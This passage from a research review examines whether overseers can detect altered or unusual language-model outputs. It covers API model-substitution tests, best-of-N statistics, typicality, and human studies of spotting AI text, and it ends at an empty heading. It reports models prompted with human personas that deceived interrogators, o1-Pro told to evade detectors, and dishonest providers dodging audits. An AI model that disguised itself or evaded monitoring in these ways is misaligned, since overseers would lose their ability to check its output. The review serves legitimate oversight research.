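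Real streams also violate the assumptions. Replies in one conversation resemble each other, so the tenth adds less evidence than the first. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples, and the number needed rises as the dependence gets stronger. More seriously, a stream may be mixed. If only one reply in ten comes from the modified chatbot, the TV between the stream and ordinary output is a tenth of what it would be if every reply did, and in the hard cases an observer needs about a hundred times as many replies.

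The two results are therefore consistent. The bound applies to a rater or reward model that must score a single response, which provides little evidence when TV is low. A developer who monitors thousands of responses can do much better, but learns only that the stream has changed, not which responses to distrust.

### Has the model behind an interface changed?

Engineers already judge streams this way. Many people use language models through an API, an interface that returns text without revealing how the provider runs the model. The provider might save money by *quantising* the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely, or by substituting a cheaper one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting such changes as a two-sample test, in which a user collects responses from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could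 have come from the same distribution. The reference is the generator's usual output rather than human writing.

The test measures how alike two responses to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then compares the average likeness of responses within each source with the average likeness across sources:

distance = (likeness within A) + (likeness within B) − 2 × (likeness between A and B).

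This distance, called the *maximum mean discrepancy*, averages zero if the sources are the same. To decide what value is large enough to be suspicious, the user repeatedly draws both sets from the trusted copy and measures how much the distance varies by chance.

In simulations, the test detected quantised or watermarked models with a median hit rate of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to identify its text.) The simulations used 25 Wikipedia prompts, completions of up to 50 tokens and an average of 10 samples per prompt. The test was much weaker at telling full-precision models from half-precision ones, but it could detect changes in a model's Wikipedia completions after brief training on computer code. Gao, Liang and Guestrin then tested 31 commercial services for Llama models in the summer of 2024, with each audit costing less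 than a dollar, and found that 11 gave output that differed from that of the weights Meta had released.

Counting matching positions can miss differences in how words are combined. If a trusted copy answers "yes, always" and "no, never" equally often, and the API answers "yes, never" and "no, always" equally often, each word is equally common in each position for both. The measured distance is therefore zero, even though the two never give the same answer. A test that counts identical whole responses would detect this quickly, but it would be useless for responses of ordinary length, because two samples almost never match exactly. *AgentProv* (2026) uses exact matches to compare an AI agent's choices from a short list of tools, where repeats are common and enough samples will reveal any difference in those choices.

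Later work has made these tests cheaper and harder to fool:

- *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one API response per prompt and finds its rank among many responses from the trusted model. If the models are the same, the ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest.
- *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the token probabilities that some APIs report, which carry more information than the sampled words. It detects changes as small as a single step of further training.
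- *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) sets out to minimise the sum of false positives and misses at low cost. For an ideal observer, that sum is exactly 1 − TV.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers dishonest providers that try to evade detection by recognising an auditor's queries, or by mixing responses from the right and wrong models, which shrinks the TV as described above. Honest providers can also be flagged by mistake, because they run the same model with different hardware, software and settings, and a test with enough samples will detect those harmless differences. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore compares an API with a pool of legitimate set-ups. It first corrects for an overall difference in randomness, then counts the responses that still look highly atypical. All 26 honest services in its test passed, and a few hundred requests were enough to detect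 a provider that replaced 10% of responses.

Even a large change in outputs does not necessarily make them worse. On coding problems, Gao, Liang and Guestrin found only a moderate correlation between the distance between two services' outputs and the difference in their accuracy. For example, two services can both fail nearly every problem but give different wrong answers.

### Best-of-N, worked exactly

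The total variation distance (TV) is usually unknown for language, but it is known for best-of-N selection. Here the observer has to tell the highest-scoring of N responses from a single unselected response to the same prompt, so the reference distribution is again the generator's usual output. We assume scores are continuous, so there are no ties.

If we draw one more response from the same distribution, each of the N + 1 responses is equally likely to have the highest score. The extra response therefore beats the winner with probability 1/(N + 1), and the winner scores higher with probability N/(N + 1), which is the AUC of an observer who sees only the scores.

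The rest follows from each response's percentile u, the share of ordinary responses that it outscores. Ordinary responses' percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A winner's percentile is below u only if all N candidates' percentiles are, which has probability uᴺ, so winners have density N·uᴺ⁻¹. This density is also the likelihood ratio for the complete response, because selection depends only on the score. An observer who knows the percentile gains nothing from reading the text, so the ideal observer's AUC is also N/(N + 1). Averaging the logarithm of the ratio over winners gives the KL divergence formula from the opening section, ln N − (N − 1)/N.

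| N | AUC | TV | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.84 |

Real language models often give the same response more than once, which leaves fewer distinct responses to choose from. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is in general an upper bound on the divergence. For example, if a model answers "Paris" every time, the best of 16 answers is still "Paris" and the true divergence is zero.

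A single response can nearly rule out selection but can never prove it. The ratio N·uᴺ⁻¹ can't exceed N, so even the highest possible score is only 16 times as likely under best-of-16 as under ordinary sampling, while a middling score is about 2,000 times less likely. The KL divergence reflects this asymmetry. It is 1.84 for N = 16, but *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the divergence in the other direction as at most N − 1 − ln N, or 12.2. Each selected response adds evidence equal, on average, to the smaller divergence, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 24 responses when N is 2 and about three when N is 16.

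An AUC of 0.94 is less useful for oversight than it seems, because the ideal observer recognizes selected responses by their high scores, which the system treats as a sign of quality. A developer who discarded responses for scoring suspiciously well would defeat the purpose of selection. The observer also only separates selected responses from unselected ones. Judging whether a particular selected response is excellent or, as in the opening section's worked example, poor and overrated requires information beyond its rank.

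### Why improbable is not the same as unusual

The ideal observer needs to know both distributions, but an overseer worried about unforeseen outputs knows at most the reference distribution. A natural shortcut is to flag outputs that have low probability under it.

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences, so one of them comes up 13% of the time, whereas 100 heads comes up about once in 38,000 attempts. Anyone who saw 100 heads would suspect a different coin, but a detector that flags improbable sequences would miss it because no sequence is more probable.

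In information theory, the ordinary sequences from a source form its *typical set*. The surprise of an outcome, in bits, is −log₂ of its probability. A source's entropy is its average surprise per toss, which is 0.47 bits for this coin. A sequence is typical if its own average surprise is close to the entropy. A run of 100 heads averages 0.15 bits, which is too predictable to be typical, while 100 tosses with 70 heads average 1.1 bits, which is too surprising.

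Generative models show the same effect. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained an image model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured the likelihood it gave to other pictures. The reference was therefore the generator's training data. New CIFAR-10 photographs took 3.464 bits per dimension, while photographs of house numbers took 2.389, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference was about 3,300 bits on average. Yet the model never generated anything that looked like a house number. Two other kinds of model trained on CIFAR-10 also gave house numbers a higher likelihood, but a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood. The summariser in the opening section, whose output was less perplexing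 on other publishers' articles than on the BBC's, may be an example of the same effect in text.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed flagging images whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. The test averages over a batch of images. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of ordinary batches. It flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more categories, even at 150 images per batch. For a model trained on faces, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR photographs overlapped so closely that the test could not work. An unusual input can have a typical likelihood. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a sequence of 90 heads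 followed by 10 tails has exactly the typical likelihood, although nobody would call it ordinary.

Most of these successes involve judging a stream of items. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) concluded that nobody had yet successfully applied typicality to single items from general distributions.

Other researchers returned to the likelihood ratio and looked for a substitute for the missing OOD distribution. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) reviews candidates including a model of background statistics, a general-purpose distribution, and a model of purely local patterns. Dividing by such a substitute can cancel the advantage of simple or repetitive material. But every substitute is a guess about what OOD outputs will look like, and if the guess is poor, the guarantee that made the ratio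 attractive no longer holds.

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, argue that for images the high likelihoods belong to regions so thin that they hold almost no probability. A likelihood for continuous data is a density, which must be multiplied by a volume to give a probability. Their method combines the likelihood with an estimate of how many directions an image can vary in locally, and treats a high likelihood in a very thin region as a warning. It matched or beat the best existing results for the same kinds of model. But there is no agreed explanation, and *Resultant* (2024) still calls the fundamental reasons unresolved. The geometric account also doesn't carry over directly to text, where each sequence of tokens has a true probability, so the coin example is a better guide there.

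*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) argues that the perplexity of any long text a language model generates must be close to a value that the model's own probabilities determine. If a long text's perplexity is well above or below this value, the model probably did not generate it in the ordinary way. But a text from another source might also have a perplexity near this value, so a match does not show that the model generated it. How often such matches occur depends on how much the typical sets of different models overlap, which the theory does not specify.

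## Can people tell a model's output from human writing?

Nearly all experiments on this question use human writing as the reference distribution, so they give only weak evidence about detecting departures from the model's training data. They give almost no evidence about detecting departures from the model's usual output, because most of the AI text in them is what the model normally writes for the given prompt.

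A rater can also spot AI text by recognizing familiar habits rather than noticing anything unfamiliar. Someone who has edited hundreds of chatbot drafts can do this, but the skill may not carry over to outputs unlike any they have seen. Automated detectors can fail in the same way. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), a detector trained on GPT-4's rewrites caught only 0.2% of GPT-5.4's. Detectors trained on a vendor's earlier versions did work for most of its new ones, and the largest failures coincided with the largest shifts in vocabulary.

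### Cues that mislead

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people to judge self-descriptions of the sort found in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings. Some came from real users and the rest from GPT-2 or GPT-3. In the three main experiments people were right 50 to 52% of the time. They agreed with each other slightly more than chance would produce, so they must have shared some beliefs about what AI text looks like. The team compared the features that made people answer "AI" with the features that actually went with AI authorship:

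| Feature of the text | Change in odds of the answer "AI" | Change in odds that it was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive content | +8% | +47% |
| Nonsensical content | +11% | +23% |
| Grammatical errors | +5% | −15% |
| Rare word pairs | +4% | −33% |
| Contractions | −5% | +13% |
| Family words | −9% | no reliable change |
| First-person pronouns | −7% | no reliable change |

People gave too little weight to repetition, which was a good clue, and took grammatical errors, rare word pairs and contractions as signs of the wrong source. A separate group judged only whether each text was nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. Labeling a text as AI-written if any of its two or three raters called it nonsensical or repetitive was 58.8% accurate, compared with 51.7% for people asked directly about the source. Part of that gain may come from combining several raters.

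Jakesch and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict people's verdicts and used them to select AI-written profiles that should seem human. New participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written, which gives a d' of about −0.4. The procedure resembles best-of-N selection with a model of human opinion as the reward, and it selected profiles that people tended to misjudge.

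A cue that fails in one genre may be useful in another. In *A moral Turing test*, participants detected a language model's moral judgements above chance, even after the researchers had made the text more human-like. They relied on first-person cues, though other cues may explain their success.

More recent raters have also missed clues. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, 786 people in groups of three chatted by text for ten minutes about a survival exercise, a moral dilemma or a film plot. They then labelled each teammate human, AI or "not sure". Nobody had told them beforehand that a teammate might be an AI agent. The agents had instructions to write casually, make occasional mistakes and use no more than 20 words at a time.

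Over 1,572 judgements, participants labelled 31.7% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the human ones as "AI". Sensitivity (d') was 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.26. The criterion c works out at about 0.54, which is a clear bias against answering "AI". The paper calls this bias slight because it measures it with β, which equals e^(c × d') and so stays near 1 whenever d' is near zero, however strong the bias. The paper says it excluded "not sure" answers from these calculations, but its published rates count them as failures to say "AI". Excluding them would give rates of 38% and 33%, which hardly changes d' but lowers c to about 0.37.

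A classifier trained on features of labelled chats from the same experiment distinguished AI from human teammates with an AUC of 0.983 (equivalent to a d' of about 3). The agents used fewer function words (such as "the" and "of") and had a more positive tone, while participants looked for quick replies, fluency and a scripted manner. Participants had no labelled examples to learn from, but the classifier's success shows that a lack of detectable differences can't explain their errors.

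The paper also concludes that the poor average did not hide a few people who were good at the task, but this is much less certain. It bases the conclusion on individual values of d', which clustered around zero. However, each person judged only two teammates. With the usual correction, someone who correctly identified one AI and one human would score a d' of only 1.3, and a guesser would get both right a quarter of the time, so a few real experts would not have stood out.

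### Choosing the machine over the person

In Turing's original test, an interrogator converses by text with a person and a machine at the same time and says which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 five-minute games with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, an online recruitment platform. One prompt told the model little more than to convince the interrogator that it was human. A longer "persona" prompt also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a baseline. The test is a two-alternative forced choice, so the interrogators' accuracy converts to d' by the formula given earlier:

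| Machine | Chosen as the human | Interrogators correct | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 44% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | 62% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% | 0.5 |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% | 1.1 |

Interrogators were wrong about GPT-4.5 with the persona 73% of the time (69% among the undergraduates and 76% among the Prolific participants). If they had been unable to tell it from a person, they would have been wrong only half the time. They were responding to a real difference but misreading it, which is negative sensitivity. People often mistake such results for evidence that the machine has become indistinguishable from a person.

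Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings and experiences in half. They were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried a standard trick such as telling the machine to ignore its instructions, but few did so. Jones and Bergen suggest these moves may have pushed the models outside their typical range of conversations. If so, people found the machine easier to spot after provoking an unusual output. But people who thought of such moves may simply have been better interrogators.

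Because five minutes is short for a conversation, the researchers ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each, with 205 new participants. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The typical conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as in the five-minute games. According to the paper, GPT-5 was one of three systems that interrogators chose as the human at least half the time.

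### Raters who are nearly always right

Some people do far better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) took non-fiction articles from eight American publications and had a language model write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle. The articles averaged 650 to 800 words, and raters saw them one at a time without titles. Four freelancers who did not use language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-written, for a d' of about 0.1, yet their average confidence was 4.0 out of 5. Five who often used language models for writing and editing flagged 93% of the AI articles and 4% of the human ones, for a d' of about 3.2.

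These five then judged four more sets, each with 30 AI and 30 human articles. The table shows the percentage of AI articles they caught and, in brackets, the percentage of human articles they wrongly flagged.

| Rater | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, told to evade detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 (3) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (7) | 90 (23) |
| 2 | 97 (0) | 80 (30) | 87 (10) | 90 (10) | 87 (10) |
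| 3 | 87 (7) | 100 (0) | 93 (0) | 17 (0) | 0 (3) |
| 4 | 90 (7) | 97 (13) | 100 (10) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| 5 | 93 (0) | 93 (7) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) |
| Majority | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (0) | 100 (0) |

The majority vote of the five raters was wrong about only one of the 300 articles. Much of this accuracy came from voting. Individually, the raters were right about 91% of the time, and if five such raters made independent mistakes, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. Their mistakes were fairly independent because they looked for different things. One noticed that the same invented names recurred (63% of the GPT-4o articles contained an Emily or a Sarah), while another mainly checked whether quotations sounded natural. An organisation that gives each output to a single rater would not get this benefit.

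Some of the raters' skill depended on clues that did not work for every model. Rater 2 relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses, had never used Claude, and did much worse on Claude's articles. But three other raters who had never used Claude caught at least 97% of its articles. Rater 3 treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, but o1-Pro used both. Jakesch and colleagues had found the same mistake with contractions. For the last set of articles, the researchers gave o1-Pro a guide to AI writing compiled from the raters' lists of clues and told it to avoid those clues, yet four of the five raters still caught 87% or more.

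The raters' explanations also changed with o1-Pro. They wrote less about signs of AI and more about what a human journalist would do, such as repeating "says" where a model varies the verb. Comparing a text with what a journalist would write is closer to noticing a departure from human writing than looking for words ChatGPT overuses. These professional raters knew edited journalism well, so they had a good reference distribution for the comparison.

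The results extend beyond English. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) had 19 researchers and students who worked with language models judge about 8,800 items in nine languages, each in their native language. Their average accuracy was 87.6%. Most tests were forced choices between a human text and an AI text. If all the tests had been forced choices, 87.6% would correspond to a d' of 1.6 and to about 79% accuracy on single texts.

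Accuracy varied widely around this average. Annotators scored 100% on Russian news and 80% on Vietnamese news, but were near chance on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles (50.7%) and Arabic dialect tweets (50.1%). Many of these figures are each based on a single annotator. The annotator for the tweets labeled 85% of GPT-4o's imitations of Levantine Arabic as human, but only 69% of the real tweets, so sensitivity was negative here too.

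### Why the results range from chance to near-perfect

Russell and colleagues favour experience with language models as the explanation for the large difference between their two groups. But the groups were tiny, and the researchers chose the experts partly by score. One expert came from the original group of five freelancers. To find more, the team recruited ten frequent users of language models with a background in writing or editing. Five failed a trial of five hard questions, and one of the other five scored below 90% on the full set of 60 articles. Some of those who failed the trial may have been unlucky, but frequent use clearly didn't guarantee accuracy. One of the poor performers also used language models daily, though not for writing.

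Larger studies find little or no effect of experience. AI literacy was unrelated to d' in the teammate study, although two judgements per person would obscure most relationships. In the three-party Turing test, neither knowledge of language models nor frequency of chatbot use had a consistent effect. The earlier *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) did find that people who knew more about language models and had played more games were more accurate. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, 1,276 participants judged images, audio and video and were right about 51% of the time, whether or not they said they were familiar with synthetic media. These studies measured general familiarity, while the experts had spent long hours correcting AI prose. That narrower experience may well help people detect AI prose, but no study has randomly assigned people to it.

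Longer texts contain more clues, and there is some direct evidence that readers benefit, though many raters still do far worse than the text would allow. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, 647 raters saw pairs of decisions from economic games, one of each pair made by a language model. They beat chance in only one game when they saw the decisions alone, but in all but one when they could also read the written justifications. Participants in the teammate study still failed even though they had enough text for a classifier to be nearly perfect. In the five-minute Turing tests, longer games were not reliably linked to better accuracy overall, though they were with Llama.

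Genre matters more consistently. Wang and colleagues think Wikipedia articles are difficult to judge because they are common in training data, which lets models imitate them closely. They also list an earlier experiment in which 203 people judged GPT-3.5's output and were right about 57% of news articles but 78% of social media comments. If the comments were shorter than the articles, that result is also evidence against length as a general explanation.

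Newer models are not consistently harder to detect across studies. Human d' was lower for GPT-5 text than for GPT-4 text in an experiment described in the next section, but people were already at chance with GPT-3's profiles in 2023, and Clark and colleagues had earlier reported 50 to 58% accuracy for stories, news and recipes by GPT-2 and GPT-3. Interrogators spotted GPT-4o about as often as ELIZA, a program some sixty years old. One annotator of Italian news caught all of GPT-4o's articles but only 88% of those from a much smaller model adapted to Italian. The prompt can matter more than the model's generation, since adding a persona to GPT-4.5 moved d' from 0.5 to −0.9. The newest model named in any of these experiments is GPT-5, from 2025, so they don't establish how well people would detect the models of late 2026.

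The two studies also differed in how they chose raters and AI text. Russell and colleagues tested selected experts, mostly on text from plain prompts. Luck does not explain the experts' scores, because their vote was wrong on only one of the 240 articles not used to select them. But because they were selected, their results show what some people can do but don't show how common such people are. Jones and Bergen tested ordinary raters on the persona prompt and the two models that had fooled people best in a preliminary study of five prompts and seven models. These choices, along with the difference between finished articles and chat, could explain much of the gap between a d' of 3.2 and one of −0.9.

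### Noticing that a known model has changed

A rater who oversees a familiar chatbot needs to notice when its replies start to differ from its usual output, even if every reply is obviously AI text. A direct test would show regular users of a model several series of its replies, switch to another version partway through some of the series, and ask whether anything had changed. The series without a switch would give the false-alarm rate.

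A search for blind tests of this kind found only automated methods like those in the previous section, so people's ability to do this may never have been measured in isolation. Users do complain about changes. *You've Changed* (2025), which proposes an automatic test for modified models, cites a 2023 Reddit post asking whether anyone else had noticed GPT-4 getting "dumber". But such posts can't show that people detect changes, since nobody counts how often users suspect a change when the model has stayed the same.

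The closest evidence comes from expert raters who were given articles by Claude and o1-Pro partway through their work. Their average confidence fell from about 4.4 to 4.2 with o1-Pro, which may mean they sensed a difference. But their task was still to label each article "human" or "AI", which they could do correctly without noticing that two articles came from different models.

Real model updates produce differences that a person could in principle see. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) used automated methods to compare two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes in style that Google had not documented. For example, the share of replies containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. A user who reads one reply from the new version will probably see no table. Over 25 independent replies to similar questions, the chance of seeing at least one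 table is 98%, compared with 16% for the old version. To recognize this as a change, the user would have to remember how rare tables used to be.

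## Does the wording of the question change what raters notice?

The evidence suggests that a question's wording can change both how well raters distinguish outputs (sensitivity, d') and how readily they flag them (the criterion, c). Most of that evidence concerns telling AI text from human text, where some experiments ask which of two texts is the AI's and others ask which is the human's. Raters who supply data for reward models usually say only which response is better.

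### Two questions with the same answer

If one of two texts is by an AI and the other is by a person, identifying either text identifies both. Zhao and colleagues tested whether it matters which one people look for. They used the Strange Stories test, in which people read a short story involving something such as a lie, an ironic remark or a misunderstanding, and then explain what a character was thinking or doing. The researchers kept only answers that earned full marks, so that nobody could spot the AI by its mistakes, and paired each of 119 GPT-4 answers with a person's answer to the same story. They later made 120 pairs from GPT-5 answers and new human answers. The reference distribution is therefore correct human answers to eight stories, which is far narrower than a model's training data.

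Each of 3,824 people judged one pair. Half looked for the AI's answer and half for the human's, and everyone rated their confidence and explained their choice in writing. Every pair appeared equally often in both orders. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also each judged the pairs that contained their own answers.

| Interrogator | AI text | d' for "Which is the AI's?" | d' for "Which is the human's?" |
|---|---|---|---|
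| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

These values are on the larger forced-choice scale described earlier. People who looked for GPT-4's answer were right about 75% of the time, and those who looked for the human's were right a little over 70% of the time. With GPT-5's answers, the figures were about 65% and 55%. Chance would not readily explain either gap.

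GPT-5 did about equally well on both questions, but the scoring left little room for a difference to appear. The team calculated d' for each pair from only four answers in each order, which limits d' to about 2.6 after the usual correction for extreme rates.

### Why a leaning cannot explain the gap

People did not reliably favour the first or second position when they judged GPT-4's answers, and even a strong bias towards one position would not have changed d'.

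A general suspicion that texts are AI-written can't explain the gap either. Suppose a person picks whichever answer seems more AI-like when asked for the AI's answer, and the other one when asked for the human's. Under both questions, the person is wrong on the same pairs, those where the human answer seems more AI-like. Suspicion makes both answers seem more AI-like and changes neither choice. So if people had used the same impressions for both questions, they would have been equally accurate on both.

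GPT-4's results show most clearly that another factor was involved. Its bias towards the first answer was strong (a c of −0.72 on the AI question and −0.37 on the human question) but cannot explain a negative d'. Its d' and c values correspond to choosing the AI's answer roughly 62% of the time when asked for the AI's and roughly 70% of the time when asked for the human's, so it mostly chose the same answer whichever question it was asked. GPT-4's answers were usually longer than the human ones, and Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4, as an interrogator, treated length as a sign of AI under one question and as a sign of a person under the other. A tendency to choose the longer answer would produce this pattern.

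A weaker habit of the same sort might explain the human results. If one person in ten had chosen GPT-5's answer whichever question they were asked, and everyone else had done equally well on both questions, accuracy would have differed by about the ten points observed. But GPT-5's answers were not longer than the human ones, so something else about them would have to attract these people.

Some people may also have misread the question because they expected to be asked for the AI's answer. By a rough estimate, misreading could explain the whole gap only if about 9% of people misread the question with GPT-4's answers and about a third did with GPT-5's. The wording was the same for both, so misreading is unlikely to be the main cause.

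More plausibly, the wording changes what raters look for. Raters asked to find the AI's answer look for habits of AI writing, such as tidy punctuation, while raters asked to find the human's answer look for signs of a person. A correct answer to a set question about a story may contain few of those signs.

### What the texts contained and what people used

Zhao and colleagues separate *encoding*, the information about the source that the texts contain, from *readout*, the interrogator's use of that information.

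To measure encoding, the team scored every answer on 12 features, including length, typing errors, punctuation, repetition, detail and conversational tone. It then fitted a logistic regression to predict which answer in each pair was the human's, based on the differences between the two. The regression was 98% accurate for the GPT-4 pairs and 93% for the GPT-5 pairs, far better than people did. GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than the human answers and had fewer typing errors. GPT-5's differed mainly in having denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. Such clues are easily lost, since proofreading the human answers would remove the difference in typing errors.

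The team used a similar regression to predict each group's choices from the same 12 features and estimate how much weight the group gave to each one. They compared these weights with the encoding weights using two cosine similarities: *overlap*, which ignores the direction of each weight, and *alignment*, which takes it into account. Suppose length is three times as informative as typing errors, with long answers pointing to AI and errors pointing to a person. An interrogator who gives length three times the weight of errors, but takes both as signs of a person, has an overlap of 1 and an alignment of −0.8. This interrogator relies on the right features but misreads length, and so gets most answers wrong.

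| Interrogator and AI text | Overlap, "AI's?" | Overlap, "human's?" | Alignment, "AI's?" | Alignment, "human's?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, GPT-4 text | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| People, GPT-5 text | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4, GPT-4 text | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.57 | −0.76 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 text | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

When people looked for the human's answer in the GPT-5 pairs, their overlap was no higher than expected from shuffled features. They also still gave weight to length, even though it no longer identified GPT-5 as it had GPT-4. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people had learned their rules of thumb from older chatbots.

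People who used chatbots at least a few times a week did not make this mistake when they looked for the AI's answer, and their d' was higher. Their experience made no consistent difference when they looked for the human's answer. This fits the idea that the question directs attention, because knowing how chatbots write helps most when looking for a chatbot's answer. But it is not strong evidence, because nobody assigned people to use chatbots often, and the confidence intervals for the two alignments with GPT-5 text overlap. Alignment is also calculated from the same choices as d', so it partly reflects the gap it is meant to explain.

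The interrogators' written explanations show whether they could report the cues they used. GPT-4o coded which features each explanation mentioned and in which direction, and two researchers checked its coding on 379 explanations. For the GPT-4 pairs, people's reports matched their choices fairly well, with an alignment of about 0.63 under both questions. For the GPT-5 pairs, people who looked for the AI's answer chose more accurately than those who looked for the human's, but they reported the features behind their choices no better than chance.

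GPT-5 made the most accurate choices, but the alignment between its explanations and its choices was only 0.30. It cited detail, readability and an analytical tone as signs of AI, but chose as if they were signs of a human writer. These figures are all group averages, so they cannot show whether any one person knew what they had relied on. Raters' reasons for flagging a reply are best treated as leads to check.

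### "Which is better?"

Developers who collect preferences do not ask raters whether a response is unfamiliar, but unfamiliarity can still affect which response the raters prefer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that raters tend to favour responses that base models consider more probable, even when the responses are equally correct. Because a base model learns only to imitate its corpus, this preference, known as typicality bias, is one of the few results about people that relate, at least roughly, to a model's training data. The bias is not necessarily a mistake. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that improbable text is often defective, and that quality falls at both ends of the likelihood range. But a low rating doesn't show whether the rater found the response unusual or bad, and a reward model trained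 on such ratings will tend to mark down a sound but unfamiliar proof.

Raters do mark down responses that plainly don't fit the prompt. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) checked crowdworkers' attention by including some pairs in which one response answered a different prompt. Such a response is far-OOD relative to the model's usual output for the prompt shown, and raters scored it lower more than 97% of the time. Anyone who reads the prompt can see this kind of mismatch, so the result is weak evidence about how raters treat near-OOD responses.

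These mismatched responses also affected raters' answers to more specific questions. Raters marked the responses as containing more factual errors, even though pairing a response with the wrong prompt doesn't make it less accurate, and the instructions told raters to judge accuracy regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a quick overall impression, which then influences their answers to specific questions.

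In the main part of the experiment, one group checked responses for ten kinds of error, while another scored overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misreadings of the request lowered it much less, so they can be harder to detect from a single score.

The group that checked for errors then gave an overall score, and in almost every case that score was more closely related to the errors than the other group's score was. The researchers call this priming, meaning that questions about errors made people count errors more heavily. Part of the effect may just be raters being consistent. A rater who wrongly believes a response contains an error will both report the error and lower the score, which strengthens the link even though the rater isn't noticing more.

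### Confident answers

Raters may miss a fault even when the question names it. Hosking and colleagues had models write in different styles, then asked crowdworkers whether each response contained factual errors and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a smaller sample themselves, up to about 60 responses per style.

| Style | Responses that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Responses that the researchers marked as factually wrong |
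|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive responses contained the most errors and received the fewest error marks. Even if every mark was correct, crowdworkers caught at most about 9% of the errors in assertive responses and 57% of those in cautious ones. The samples are small, the models date from 2023, and the researchers knew what they were testing, but ranking the response types by number of errors gives the exact reverse of ranking them by number of error marks.

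Within one style, this could be purely a change of criterion, with confident wording making raters less willing to report an error. But when styles are mixed, as they are in any real collection of responses, a criterion that changes with style lowers d'. Raters are then in effect using style as evidence of whether a response contains an error, and here that evidence was misleading.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely too much on overconfident models in several languages. It also finds that 80% of the expressions GPT-4o used to signal certainty or doubt in Mandarin were strong ones, compared with 42% in English, so a tone that is ordinary in one language could be unusual in another. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, warns that style is hard to separate from genuine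 preference and that a slow reply may lose votes regardless of its content.

What raters notice may also depend on the other response in the pair. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered one stylistic feature at a time to create pairs of responses, then compared people's preferences on those pairs with preferences in ordinary training data, where features occur together. The paper suggests that a feature may be more noticeable when it is the only difference.

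### "Is it correct?"

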